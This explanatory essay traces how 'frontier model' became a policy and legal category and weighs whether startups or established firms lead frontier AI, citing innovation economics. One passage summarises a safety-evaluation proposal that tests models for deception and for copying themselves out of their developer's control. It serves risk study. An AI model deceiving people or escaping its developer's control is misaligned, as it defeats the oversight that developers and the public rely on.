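# The "frontier model" category: how the label arose, why startups have often led, and who counts as a frontier developer

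## How "frontier model" became a category

A frontier model is, in ordinary use, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is, because newer models have overtaken it. Between 2022 and 2026, the category became the basis for a programme of safety research, an industry body, two international summits and, in California and New York, legal duties, although people never agreed on exactly what it meant. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still found no single agreed definition, and one of the competing views it listed was that "frontier AI" is just hype.

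### Some basic terms

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Nearly every frontier model is a foundation model, but most foundation models are far less capable than those at the frontier.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is, for instance, a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Several American legal definitions set a threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take nearly 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law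 & AI, explains that lawmakers find training compute convenient because capability tends to rise with it and a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology arrives, and an entrant is a firm that comes into a market with a new technology. An entrant can be old and rich, as long as the market is new to it. A startup is a young company founded independently of any established firm, even if it later takes money from one. By this definition, Anthropic is a startup even though Google has backed it, and DeepMind was a startup until Google bought it in 2014. As early as 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had far more resources than universities and could still afford to train the largest models.

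### Early uses

No source credits anyone with coining "frontier model". People had long talked about research frontiers, so several writers may have arrived at the phrase separately. In *Frontier AI*, the investor Matt Turck (2018) used the related phrase for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think as broadly as a human. Turck worked with founders who struggled to make even narrow AI products work, and he wrote the post to report what research laboratories were doing. His "frontier" was a line of research that came before commercial products, rather than a class of existing models.

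The earliest documented use of "frontier model" by an AI laboratory in roughly the present sense is in a footnote from February 2022, though older ones may well exist. The footnote appears in Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), which argues that the general performance of large models improves predictably with scale, while their specific abilities are hard to predict. To show how much the cost of entry had risen, the paper uses the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student had trained about ten years earlier on one desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. AlexNet is not a generative model, so the footnote justifies the comparison by explaining that it was, at the time, "a frontier model in terms of computational consumption". Elsewhere, the paper puts the cost of training "frontier generative models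 like GPT-3" at roughly one to ten million dollars.

That footnote already contains two ideas found in later uses of the term. "At the time" makes the frontier relative to other models of the day, and "computational consumption" measures it by compute. In 2022 nobody had to choose between them, because the largest models were mostly also the best. The footnote does not mention danger, and AlexNet was an image classifier.

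The next recorded use of "frontier model" is in a pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion from investors over two years. Anthropic said in the deck that it would build a "frontier model" with the working name Claude-Next, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). An extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* describes the planned model as ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, so the term here referred to a model that did not exist yet and was meant to surpass all those that did. The billion dollars is a hundred times the upper figure that Anthropic's researchers had given fourteen months earlier, though the two sums may not cover the same costs.

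### The research use: where to look for danger

A month later, policy researchers took up the word for a different purpose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for the ability and tendency to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and researchers from bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

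The paper proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could do, and the paper lists nine abilities to check, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. A developer would first test weaker models for early warnings, then test the new model at intervals during training, and would delay or pause the run if the results were bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors would get access before release. As a deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb, a model would be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it misbehaved.

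A programme like that is expensive, so it needs a way to choose which models to test, and the "frontier" label provided one. Shevlane and colleagues "loosely" defined frontier models as those that are close to, or above, the average capability of the most capable existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The definition included capability because a model that succeeds at more tasks has more ways to do harm, and novelty because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. Under this definition, a model that reproduced a leader's abilities at the same scale and by the same methods would not count. Most later definitions kept the capability condition but dropped the novelty condition, and with it half of the original argument for treating these models as special.

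A footnote acknowledges that measuring "average capabilities" would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. That is tolerable in a research agenda, where the reader only needs to know roughly which models are meant, but it would be unworkable in a statute.

The paper also made an argument that mattered more for law. The European Union's draft AI Act sorted risk by application, so a system for sifting job applicants, say, was "high-risk" because of its use. Shevlane and colleagues responded that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a setting that looked harmless, so regulators also needed a way to assess the model itself. "Frontier" was the name for the models that needed this assessment. The paper argued that extreme risk would plausibly be concentrated at the frontier in the near term, but offered no measurements to support this.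 Within months, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a survey of usage posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the obvious objection that models behind the frontier may also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a larger and more varied set of people will have access to them.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues went further and made severe danger part of the definition. In a passage that the Forum survey quotes, they explained that they avoided the name "general-purpose AI" because EU legislators were already using it for something broader.

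### The companies adopt it

On 26 July 2023 two startups, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two incumbents, Google and Microsoft, launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), promised safety research, a public library of tests, shared best practices, channels for passing information to governments, and support for uses of AI such as early cancer detection. The purpose was self-regulation. No government had yet told these companies how to test a model, and the announcement presented industry standards as a contribution to whatever governments might do.

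Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models as the Forum defined them, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to join in the work. The four existing members had written the definition, which now helped determine who could join. Admission mattered little in 2023, so this is weak grounds for suspicion, but it is the first case of frontier companies deciding what counts as the frontier. Amazon and Meta joined later, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer in the trade publication PPC Land, puts the membership at six. Members' fees fund the Forum, which describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby. Its current definition deliberately covers more than state-of-the-art models so that more companies can take part.

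"Frontier" had competitors at this point. Microsoft's policy writing in May 2023 preferred "highly capable foundation model", and the Forum survey records one policy specialist who regarded the two as near-synonyms. The survey suggests that industry had converged on "frontier", so using it might make people sound friendlier to industry than they intended. The word also suggests discovery and had been popular in Washington, from Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed "Endless Frontier Act", though one person consulted for the survey associated it with American expansion and colonialism. A name like "dangerous model" would have covered some of the same ground, but four companies probably wouldn't have founded a forum under it.

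### The summits

The British government brought the term into diplomacy. Although it had a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, it chose the narrower term "frontier AI" for the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park that November. This narrowed the summit's agenda. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described an industry in which a few well-resourced organisations build the best models and many smaller ones build products on top of them. It put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and expected this to rise to hundreds of millions, or even billions, before long. The narrower focus was probably attractive partly because the few companies involved could all meet together, whereas a summit on AI in general would have had to cover everything from hiring software to facial recognition.

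The companies responded in the same vocabulary. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an update for the summit, described the outside testing of GPT-4 before its release as a search for "frontier risks": help with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, more dangerous cyberattacks, harmful use of tools, and self-replication. Here "frontier" describes the hazard rather than the model. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the US Senate in a written statement that a major reason Anthropic exists is the belief that safety research on "frontier" systems is necessary. If that belief is right, a safety-minded startup has a reason to build the most powerful models it can.

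At the next summit, in Seoul, the UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The companies that signed agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks from their most advanced models and at what point they would judge a risk intolerable. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. Probably only a few of them had a model that equalled the best of May 2024. But the commitments were voluntary, and the hosts of a summit benefit from every extra signature, so a company could be included in the frontier group if it only aspired to build such models.

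The promised documents helped make "frontier" a standard corporate term. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by March 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both written in 2023, do not have "Frontier" in their titles, but at least six of the other policies do, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Cohere.

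The meaning of the term has continued to widen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies "frontier AI" to leading models in specialised fields as well as general ones, and to agents, groups of agents and robots built on such models. A reader who knows the term only from 2023 writing could easily misread that report.

### The other official names

Governments that wrote binding rules in the same period mostly chose different terms. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "dual-use foundation model". The EU's AI Act never uses the word "frontier" and regulates the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats these terms, which are not synonyms, as different attempts to address the same problem: the most advanced systems raise regulatory difficulties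 that less advanced ones do not.

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, and it directs attention to weapons and national security. "Systemic risk" is familiar from bank regulation and suggests damage that spreads through a whole market or society. Unlike those terms, "frontier" only compares a model with other models, and taken literally it leaves open whether the leading model is dangerous at all. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which he revised after the Seoul summit, distinguishes the more technical terms. A frontier model is a special type of general-purpose model, identified by comparison with existing capabilities. "General-purpose" stresses the breadth of what a model can do, and "foundation" stresses its place in a supply chain, as a base for other people's products.

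In practice the groups overlap heavily among the most advanced models but differ more among less advanced ones. A model trained in 2024 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP by a company well behind the leaders falls under the European rules, because the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. But it stayed below the 10^26 at which the American order required reports, and few engineers would have called it a frontier model. A company with customers on both continents has to use both sets of terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, contains a section on "systemic risk analysis".

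The choice between these terms matters in a legal text, though people often use them interchangeably. Courts in many countries give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives an example of how much a phrase can matter. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s forbade states to place weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space along a path that was not, strictly, an orbit.

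### From models to developers

*What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, applies the label to whatever models are currently the state of the art. That is a fair account of the word, but no company could comply with a law that defined it this way. A developer needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply, and under a purely relative test that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. So when American states wrote "frontier" into law, they tied it to a fixed amount of training compute. California's first attempt, SB 1047, had the word in its title but regulated "covered models", and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California's SB 53 does define a "frontier model", as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form signed on 27 March 2026, uses the same threshold.

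Both statutes also define "frontier developer", a term that was already in use. Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "frontier AI developers" in 2023, and Schuett defines one as any organisation that develops frontier AI models. In an earlier article, Schuett and other co-authors had called much the same companies "AGI labs", which they identified by the stated goal of building AGI. Replacing "AGI lab" with "frontier AI developer" changed the test from a company's stated goal to what it has made. The statutes also add a tier, the "large frontier developer", for frontier developers that have annual revenue above $500 million, as Rijo reports.

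The shift from "frontier model" to "frontier developer" matters, first, because a model cannot have obligations. An organisation has to publish the safety framework, report incidents and guard the model against theft, and it still exists after retiring the model that first brought it under the law. If duties attached to each model separately, they would have to start again with every release, and much of what could go wrong happens inside a company before any release.

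Once a law regulates the company, however, it can use criteria unrelated to the company's models, such as a revenue threshold. Two firms could train identical models with identical compute, and only the one with revenue above the threshold would face the heavier duties. An incumbent may pass the threshold through its older business before it has trained anything, while a startup may train one of the best models in the world and stay below the threshold until its sales grow enough.

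## The case that startups originate frontier AI

Startups have built some of the best AI models in the world. OpenAI led the field from 2020 to 2023, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the start of December 2026, although neither company existed before December 2015. Throughout those years, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had more money, computers and customers. Established firms also supplied many of the parts, including the transformer, the neural-network design from Google that most of these models use. The case for startups requires only that new companies were repeatedly the first to combine those parts into models that everyone else had to match.

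### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when many AI researchers avoided the subject. Their first famous result, in 2013, was a single method that learned to play seven Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, without new rules written for each game. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human on three. Google bought the company a few weeks later, so DeepMind's better-known successes, such as AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, came from an incumbent's laboratory.

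OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk chaired it, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead its research. Backers pledged a billion dollars but gave only a fraction of that. The founders partly wanted a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind and employed much of the field's talent. For its first few years OpenAI, like DeepMind, worked largely on training programs by trial and error in games and simulations, and less on language. In 2019 its programs beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

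Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about safety and direction, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had built GPT-3, so they started with practical knowledge that few people outside OpenAI had. In their early papers, they tried to work out what happens inside small language models and how to train a helpful assistant from human ratings. In December 2022 they published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles.

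### The GPT sequence

In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network turned out to track whether a review was favourable. This suggested that a network could learn useful things about language from prediction alone.

The first GPT, in June 2018, applied the idea to a transformer with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained it on several thousand unpublished books, then a little more on each task they wanted it to do. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks with no extra training. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. A user could show it a few examples of a task in the prompt, and it would often continue the pattern correctly. The method had changed little between versions, and most of the improvement came from more text and computation.

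GPT-3 still tended to continue a question rather than answer it. In early 2022, OpenAI published a way to fix this, in which people wrote good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI then trained the model towards the answers people preferred. Raters preferred the results of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat page that used a larger model of this kind, and a million people signed up within five days.

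The bet on scale was largely OpenAI's, and it paid off before most incumbents had matched it. ChatGPT is a more mixed example of a startup originating frontier AI. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not let the public use it freely. Meta put Galactica, a language model for science, online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the demo after three days of complaints about invented facts. OpenAI's advantage in November 2022 was therefore partly that it was more willing to release a model. But Anthropic also had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, so big companies weren't the only cautious ones.

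OpenAI advanced the frontier again in September 2024 with o1-preview, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Other developers, old and new, soon adopted the approach.

### Later entrants: DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek, the first company to make a serious rival to o1 freely available, does not fit neatly into the category of "startup". Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. It therefore grew out of an established firm, but that firm did not sell AI, so DeepSeek was still a new entrant to the industry. In January 2025 it released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run them, and it described a training method whose details OpenAI had kept secret.

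Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin and others founded in Beijing the same year, came close to the frontier by a different route. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with switching very quickly to reasoning models, and Moonshot with executing well on known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. It calls Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, a "true frontier model", made with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI have.

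*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) roughly measures how near these companies have come, using scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

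Figures like these may overstate the Chinese entrants' capabilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and more probably six. He argued that it did better on benchmarks than in practice and that Moonshot had partly distilled it from Claude (distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026, giving 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, but the new tests were also harder, which may explain some of the change.

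According to SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, the first open model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, released in 2023 by Meta, an established firm. Raschka puts Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the frontier at its release, closer than R1 or K3. DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a newcomer with good researchers can get close to the frontier within two or three years. Neither has yet had the world's best model on these measures, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI that newcomers advance the frontier.

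### Who leads in December 2026

On 3 December, the best publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points on the scale Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, came from an incumbent, Amazon. It scored 323 and was about six months behind the closed leaders.

The lead had changed several times that year. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first on the main Artificial Analysis index, with Anthropic and Google close behind (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later led the best model from any other company by about five points (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). Google went more than seven months without releasing a new proprietary model above its lighter "Flash" class. It returned to the top three at the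 end of September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top five places on the new version of the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was available only to selected users, took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By 18 November, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

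Two startups held the top two places by a small margin. Fable 5.2 led at its most expensive setting, but one setting lower it tied with its main rivals at 62, as thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

A ranking by users' preferences gives a different order. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's models held the first three places for the week of 23 to 29 November on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. Meta's Muse Wonder tied with the third. Anthropic took fifth to tenth place, and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten. But Anthropic held the first three places on Arena's separate board for building web pages. People vote for pleasant answers as well as correct ones, so the test scores are probably a better guide for the hardest work. Still, Google's ranking is evidence against the claim that incumbents can't lead.

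### Why a dominant firm might invest less

The events so far could be the result of luck at a small number of companies, but long before language models existed, economists had proposed general reasons why startups often lead.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its old product and would earn 150 from a new product that replaces it. The incumbent gains only 50 by switching. An outsider who displaces it has no old profit to lose and gains the full 150. If developing the new product costs the equivalent of 80 a year, the outsider will go ahead and the incumbent won't. Economists call this the replacement effect.

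The idea goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which analyzes an invention that lowers the cost of making one unit from *c* to *c′*. A monopolist earns a profit of *P* before the invention and *P′* after it, so its incentive to invent is *P′ − P*. Arrow compared this with the incentive of an inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry. If the saving is so large that even a monopolist would now charge less than the old cost, the inventor can set a royalty that collects all of *P′*. If the saving is smaller, the royalty can't exceed *c − c′* per unit, because firms would otherwise keep using the old method. The inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, because a competitive industry sells more units.

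Two details of Arrow's derivation limit its use here. Arrow assumed that in the monopolised industry only the monopolist could invent and nobody else could enter, so the outsider who takes over the market is a later adaptation. Arrow also showed that the *ratio* between the two incentives shrinks as inventions get bigger. If the new product in the example would earn 1,000 instead of 150, the incumbent gains 900 and the outsider 1,000, so the incumbent has almost as much reason to invent. The replacement effect can therefore explain much of Google's caution only if Google expected language models to earn not vastly more than search advertising already did. If Google expected them to transform the whole economy, it should have been nearly as eager as OpenAI.

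The other objection is that incumbents know outsiders may challenge them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist under threat will invent first and patent the result, because it loses more from competition than a competitor would gain. But they assumed that a firm that spends enough is certain to succeed. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, made success uncertain and reached the opposite conclusion for inventions that give the winner most of the market. Reinganum (1984) summarized the result in a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, saying that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time.

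A calculation much cruder than Reinganum's model shows why uncertainty has this effect. Let *q* be the chance that a challenger succeeds this year and takes the whole market. If the incumbent does not invent, it keeps its 100 only when the challenger fails, so it gets 100 × (1 − *q*) on average. If it invents first, it gets 150. Its gain from inventing is the difference, 50 + 100*q*. This gain rises from 50 when displacement is impossible, as in the original example, to 150 when displacement is certain, which equals the challenger's gain. At a 10% chance of displacement it is 60, so the incumbent's incentive to spend is well under half the challenger's.

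For search, this suggests that Google would underinvest while a chatbot seemed unlikely to replace its main product, and would spend heavily once the threat became plausible. That is roughly what happened. Google's managers declared an internal "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and three years later the company was alternating with the startups in first place.

In another paper, Reinganum extended the analysis to a series of inventions, in which each winner has a monopoly only until a more inventive challenger replaces it. OpenAI became the incumbent in chatbots after 2022, and Anthropic's rise fits this model well. Google's return in October 2026 fits less well, because Google, which overtook the startups, was older and richer than either.

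### Why a dominant firm might try and fail

These models concern how much a firm wants to invest. A firm may also spend the money and get less for it.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. For a maker of ceiling fans, better blades are an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning is a radical one because both the parts and their arrangement are new. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it uses much the same blade, motor and controls in a new arrangement. Since the parts are familiar, the maker can underestimate how hard the change is.

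They proposed that once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop experimenting with how the parts fit together and work on improving the parts themselves. The firms' knowledge of the arrangement becomes part of their routines, such as who talks to whom, which information managers notice, and which solutions engineers try first. When the best arrangement changes, firms that follow those routines keep solving the old problem and may take years to see why.

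Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers. In the mid-1970s, competitors began selling much smaller and more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior technology. Sony, then small and fairly new, used such radios to enter the American market. RCA remained a follower even after Sony succeeded, although Sony was making its radios under licence from RCA.

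Henderson and Clark tested their account on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines used to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Later work on the same industry looked separately at firms' willingness to invest and their ability to innovate. It found that established firms invested more than entrants in incremental improvements, as the economic theory predicts. But when established firms pursued radical innovations, their research was much less productive than the entrants'.

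Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that established firms miss disruptive products because they listen to good customers. In Christensen's sense, a disruptive product is at first worse by the standards of the main market, but it is simpler or cheaper and suits some smaller group. Makers of 8-inch disk drives sold to minicomputer companies, which wanted more capacity. The new 5.25-inch drives held less, so those customers didn't want them, and the firms that sold them for desktop computers were mostly new. The small drives then improved until minicomputer companies could use them too. The established makers had acted rationally in serving their existing customers and avoiding a small market with low margins.

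### Do the theories fit language models?

Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on the economics of AI, applied this literature to language models in a short note and called the application speculative. Google had produced the transformer, and laboratories at Google, Meta and Microsoft had long been among the most important in AI. But the openly disruptive products had come mostly from relative newcomers. Besiroglu named OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere for language and Stability AI for images, and saw a resemblance between this pattern and the cases of Xerox and RCA.

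Christensen's theory fits part of this history well. In 2018 Google used the transformer to build BERT, a model that was excellent at interpreting text, and in 2019 it applied BERT to search queries. This improved a product that Google's customers already used, as Christensen would expect of an incumbent. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a poor search engine when it launched. It made up facts, gave no sources and knew little about recent events, but people found other uses for it.

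Other parts of these theories fit badly. Christensen's disruptive products are usually cheap to make, whereas a chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results, and the model behind it was very expensive to train. GPT-3 was also mostly a larger version of GPT-2, which is close to what Henderson and Clark call incremental innovation, where established firms should have the advantage. Their account fits the product better than the model, because the product offered one general system behind a chat box instead of many specialised systems inside many services. Whether a technology is disruptive also depends on the firm. Christensen later argued that the internet disrupted department stores but suited catalogue retailers, who already sold at a distance. Language models threatened Google's search business, while Microsoft, which had only a small share of search, had much less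 to lose by backing OpenAI.

Google had largely followed Christensen's advice that an incumbent set up a separate organisation to pursue the disruptive product without answering to the main business. DeepMind kept its own leadership in London and could work for years on problems with no obvious product. Google Brain, a second laboratory in California, also had wide freedom. As Besiroglu pointed out, this independence does not seem to have been enough to put Google in front.

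A defender of Christensen can reply that Google applied only half of his remedy. The separate unit is supposed to have its own customers and be content with small early sales. DeepMind had freedom in research, but it had no business of its own selling a chatbot to the public, and a mistake by such a product would have embarrassed all of Google. The reply has some merit, but in April 2023 Google did the reverse of what Christensen would have advised. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain and tied the combined laboratory more closely to its products. By October 2026 Google had the top-scoring model. It was also spending far more by then, so the merger may not be the reason, but the result makes it hard to argue that a lack of independence had held Google back.

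There is also a selection problem, because investors funded many AI startups and people remember the ones that won. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised more than a billion dollars to build leading models, but Microsoft hired most of its staff two years later. Of the four newcomers that Besiroglu named, only OpenAI and Anthropic were still at the frontier in late 2026. A new company that bet heavily on scale had perhaps a modest chance of leading, but there were many more such startups than companies like Google.

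## The case that established firms make the frontier possible

OpenAI and Anthropic built their models around a network design that Google published, trained them largely on computers that Microsoft, Amazon and Google owned, and took billions of dollars from the same three companies. The opposing account is therefore that a startup can finish a frontier model first only because established firms supply the ideas, computers and money, and largely set the terms.

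### The transformer

In 2017 the best translation programs processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a network that compares all the words with one another at once and learns how much weight to give each comparison. Older networks had already added this weighting, known as attention, to other methods, but the transformer used nothing else to relate words to each other. Chips that do many calculations in parallel could train it much faster, which later made far larger models practical.

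All eight authors did the work at Google. Their larger model beat every earlier English-to-German system after three and a half days of training on one machine with eight graphics chips. It used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the estimate for GPT-4. Many universities could have afforded that final run, though perhaps not the "countless" variants that the team tried first. So Google's computing power had little to do with this invention. Google contributed by employing these people together, letting them pursue an unproven idea and allowing them to publish it, which made the design available to every competitor. All eight later left the company, one of them for OpenAI and several to found startups.

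### Who led by 2023

One famous paper does not prove that incumbents supplied most of the ideas. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch, compared companies using three sets of data. The first was 66,175 AI publications from January 2010 to June 2023, and the second was estimates of the training compute behind publicly announced models. The third was a list of 26 company innovations behind large language models, with a record of which ones the ten largest publicly documented language models used. The study counted DeepMind separately from Google because DeepMind had long run its own affairs.

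| Measure | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|
| Publications | Microsoft (14,550), then Google (10,094); OpenAI had the fewest (163) |
| Total citations | Google, then Microsoft |
| Average citations per publication | OpenAI (125) and DeepMind (91), against 43 for Google and 23 for Microsoft |
| Largest training run | OpenAI's GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP), then Google's PaLM 2 (7 × 10^24) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (4 × 10^24) |
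| Times that large models adopted its innovations | Google (55), OpenAI (19), Meta (13) |

Google and Microsoft published the most papers, while OpenAI led on citations per paper and on the size of its largest model. Google's largest announced training run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years, or roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI's grew a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year, and Cottier and colleagues credit its partnership with Microsoft for part of that speed. But money alone did not put a company in front. Meta had plenty, and its largest run never exceeded a sixth of the record size.

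The count of adopted innovations is the best evidence for the incumbents but also the least reliable measure. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat this result with particular caution. Three of the 26 innovations come from the transformer paper alone. None of the ten models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the researchers left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little was publicly known about how they worked. The count therefore reflects whose ideas spread among other developers before mid-2023. Google's lead of nearly three to one would probably survive most changes to the list. OpenAI's second place is less secure, because Meta would overtake it if the list omitted just the technique of prompting a model with examples.

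### Who profits from an invention

Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, tried to explain why imitators, customers and other firms often gain more from an innovation than the innovator does. His answer depends partly on how easily others can copy the innovation and who owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to bring the innovation to market, such as factories, distribution, servicing and a trusted name. If copying is easy and a few firms control essential complementary assets, those firms can take most of the profit.

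*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, uses the example of the CAT scanner. The British company EMI, which also sold records and films, brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. The machine was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already had sales and service networks for medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the year the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

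Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied this theory to generative AI in 2024. They thought patents would protect foundation models poorly, but that developers could keep a model's parameters secret and that much of the skill of training was hard to learn without working alongside people who had it. They then named six complementary assets:

- the computers and software for training;
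- the means to run a finished model for many users;
- expertise in safety and governance;
- influence over the benchmarks that people use to compare models;
- training data, including data that only a rich company can license;
- feedback from users, which can improve a model and so attract more users.

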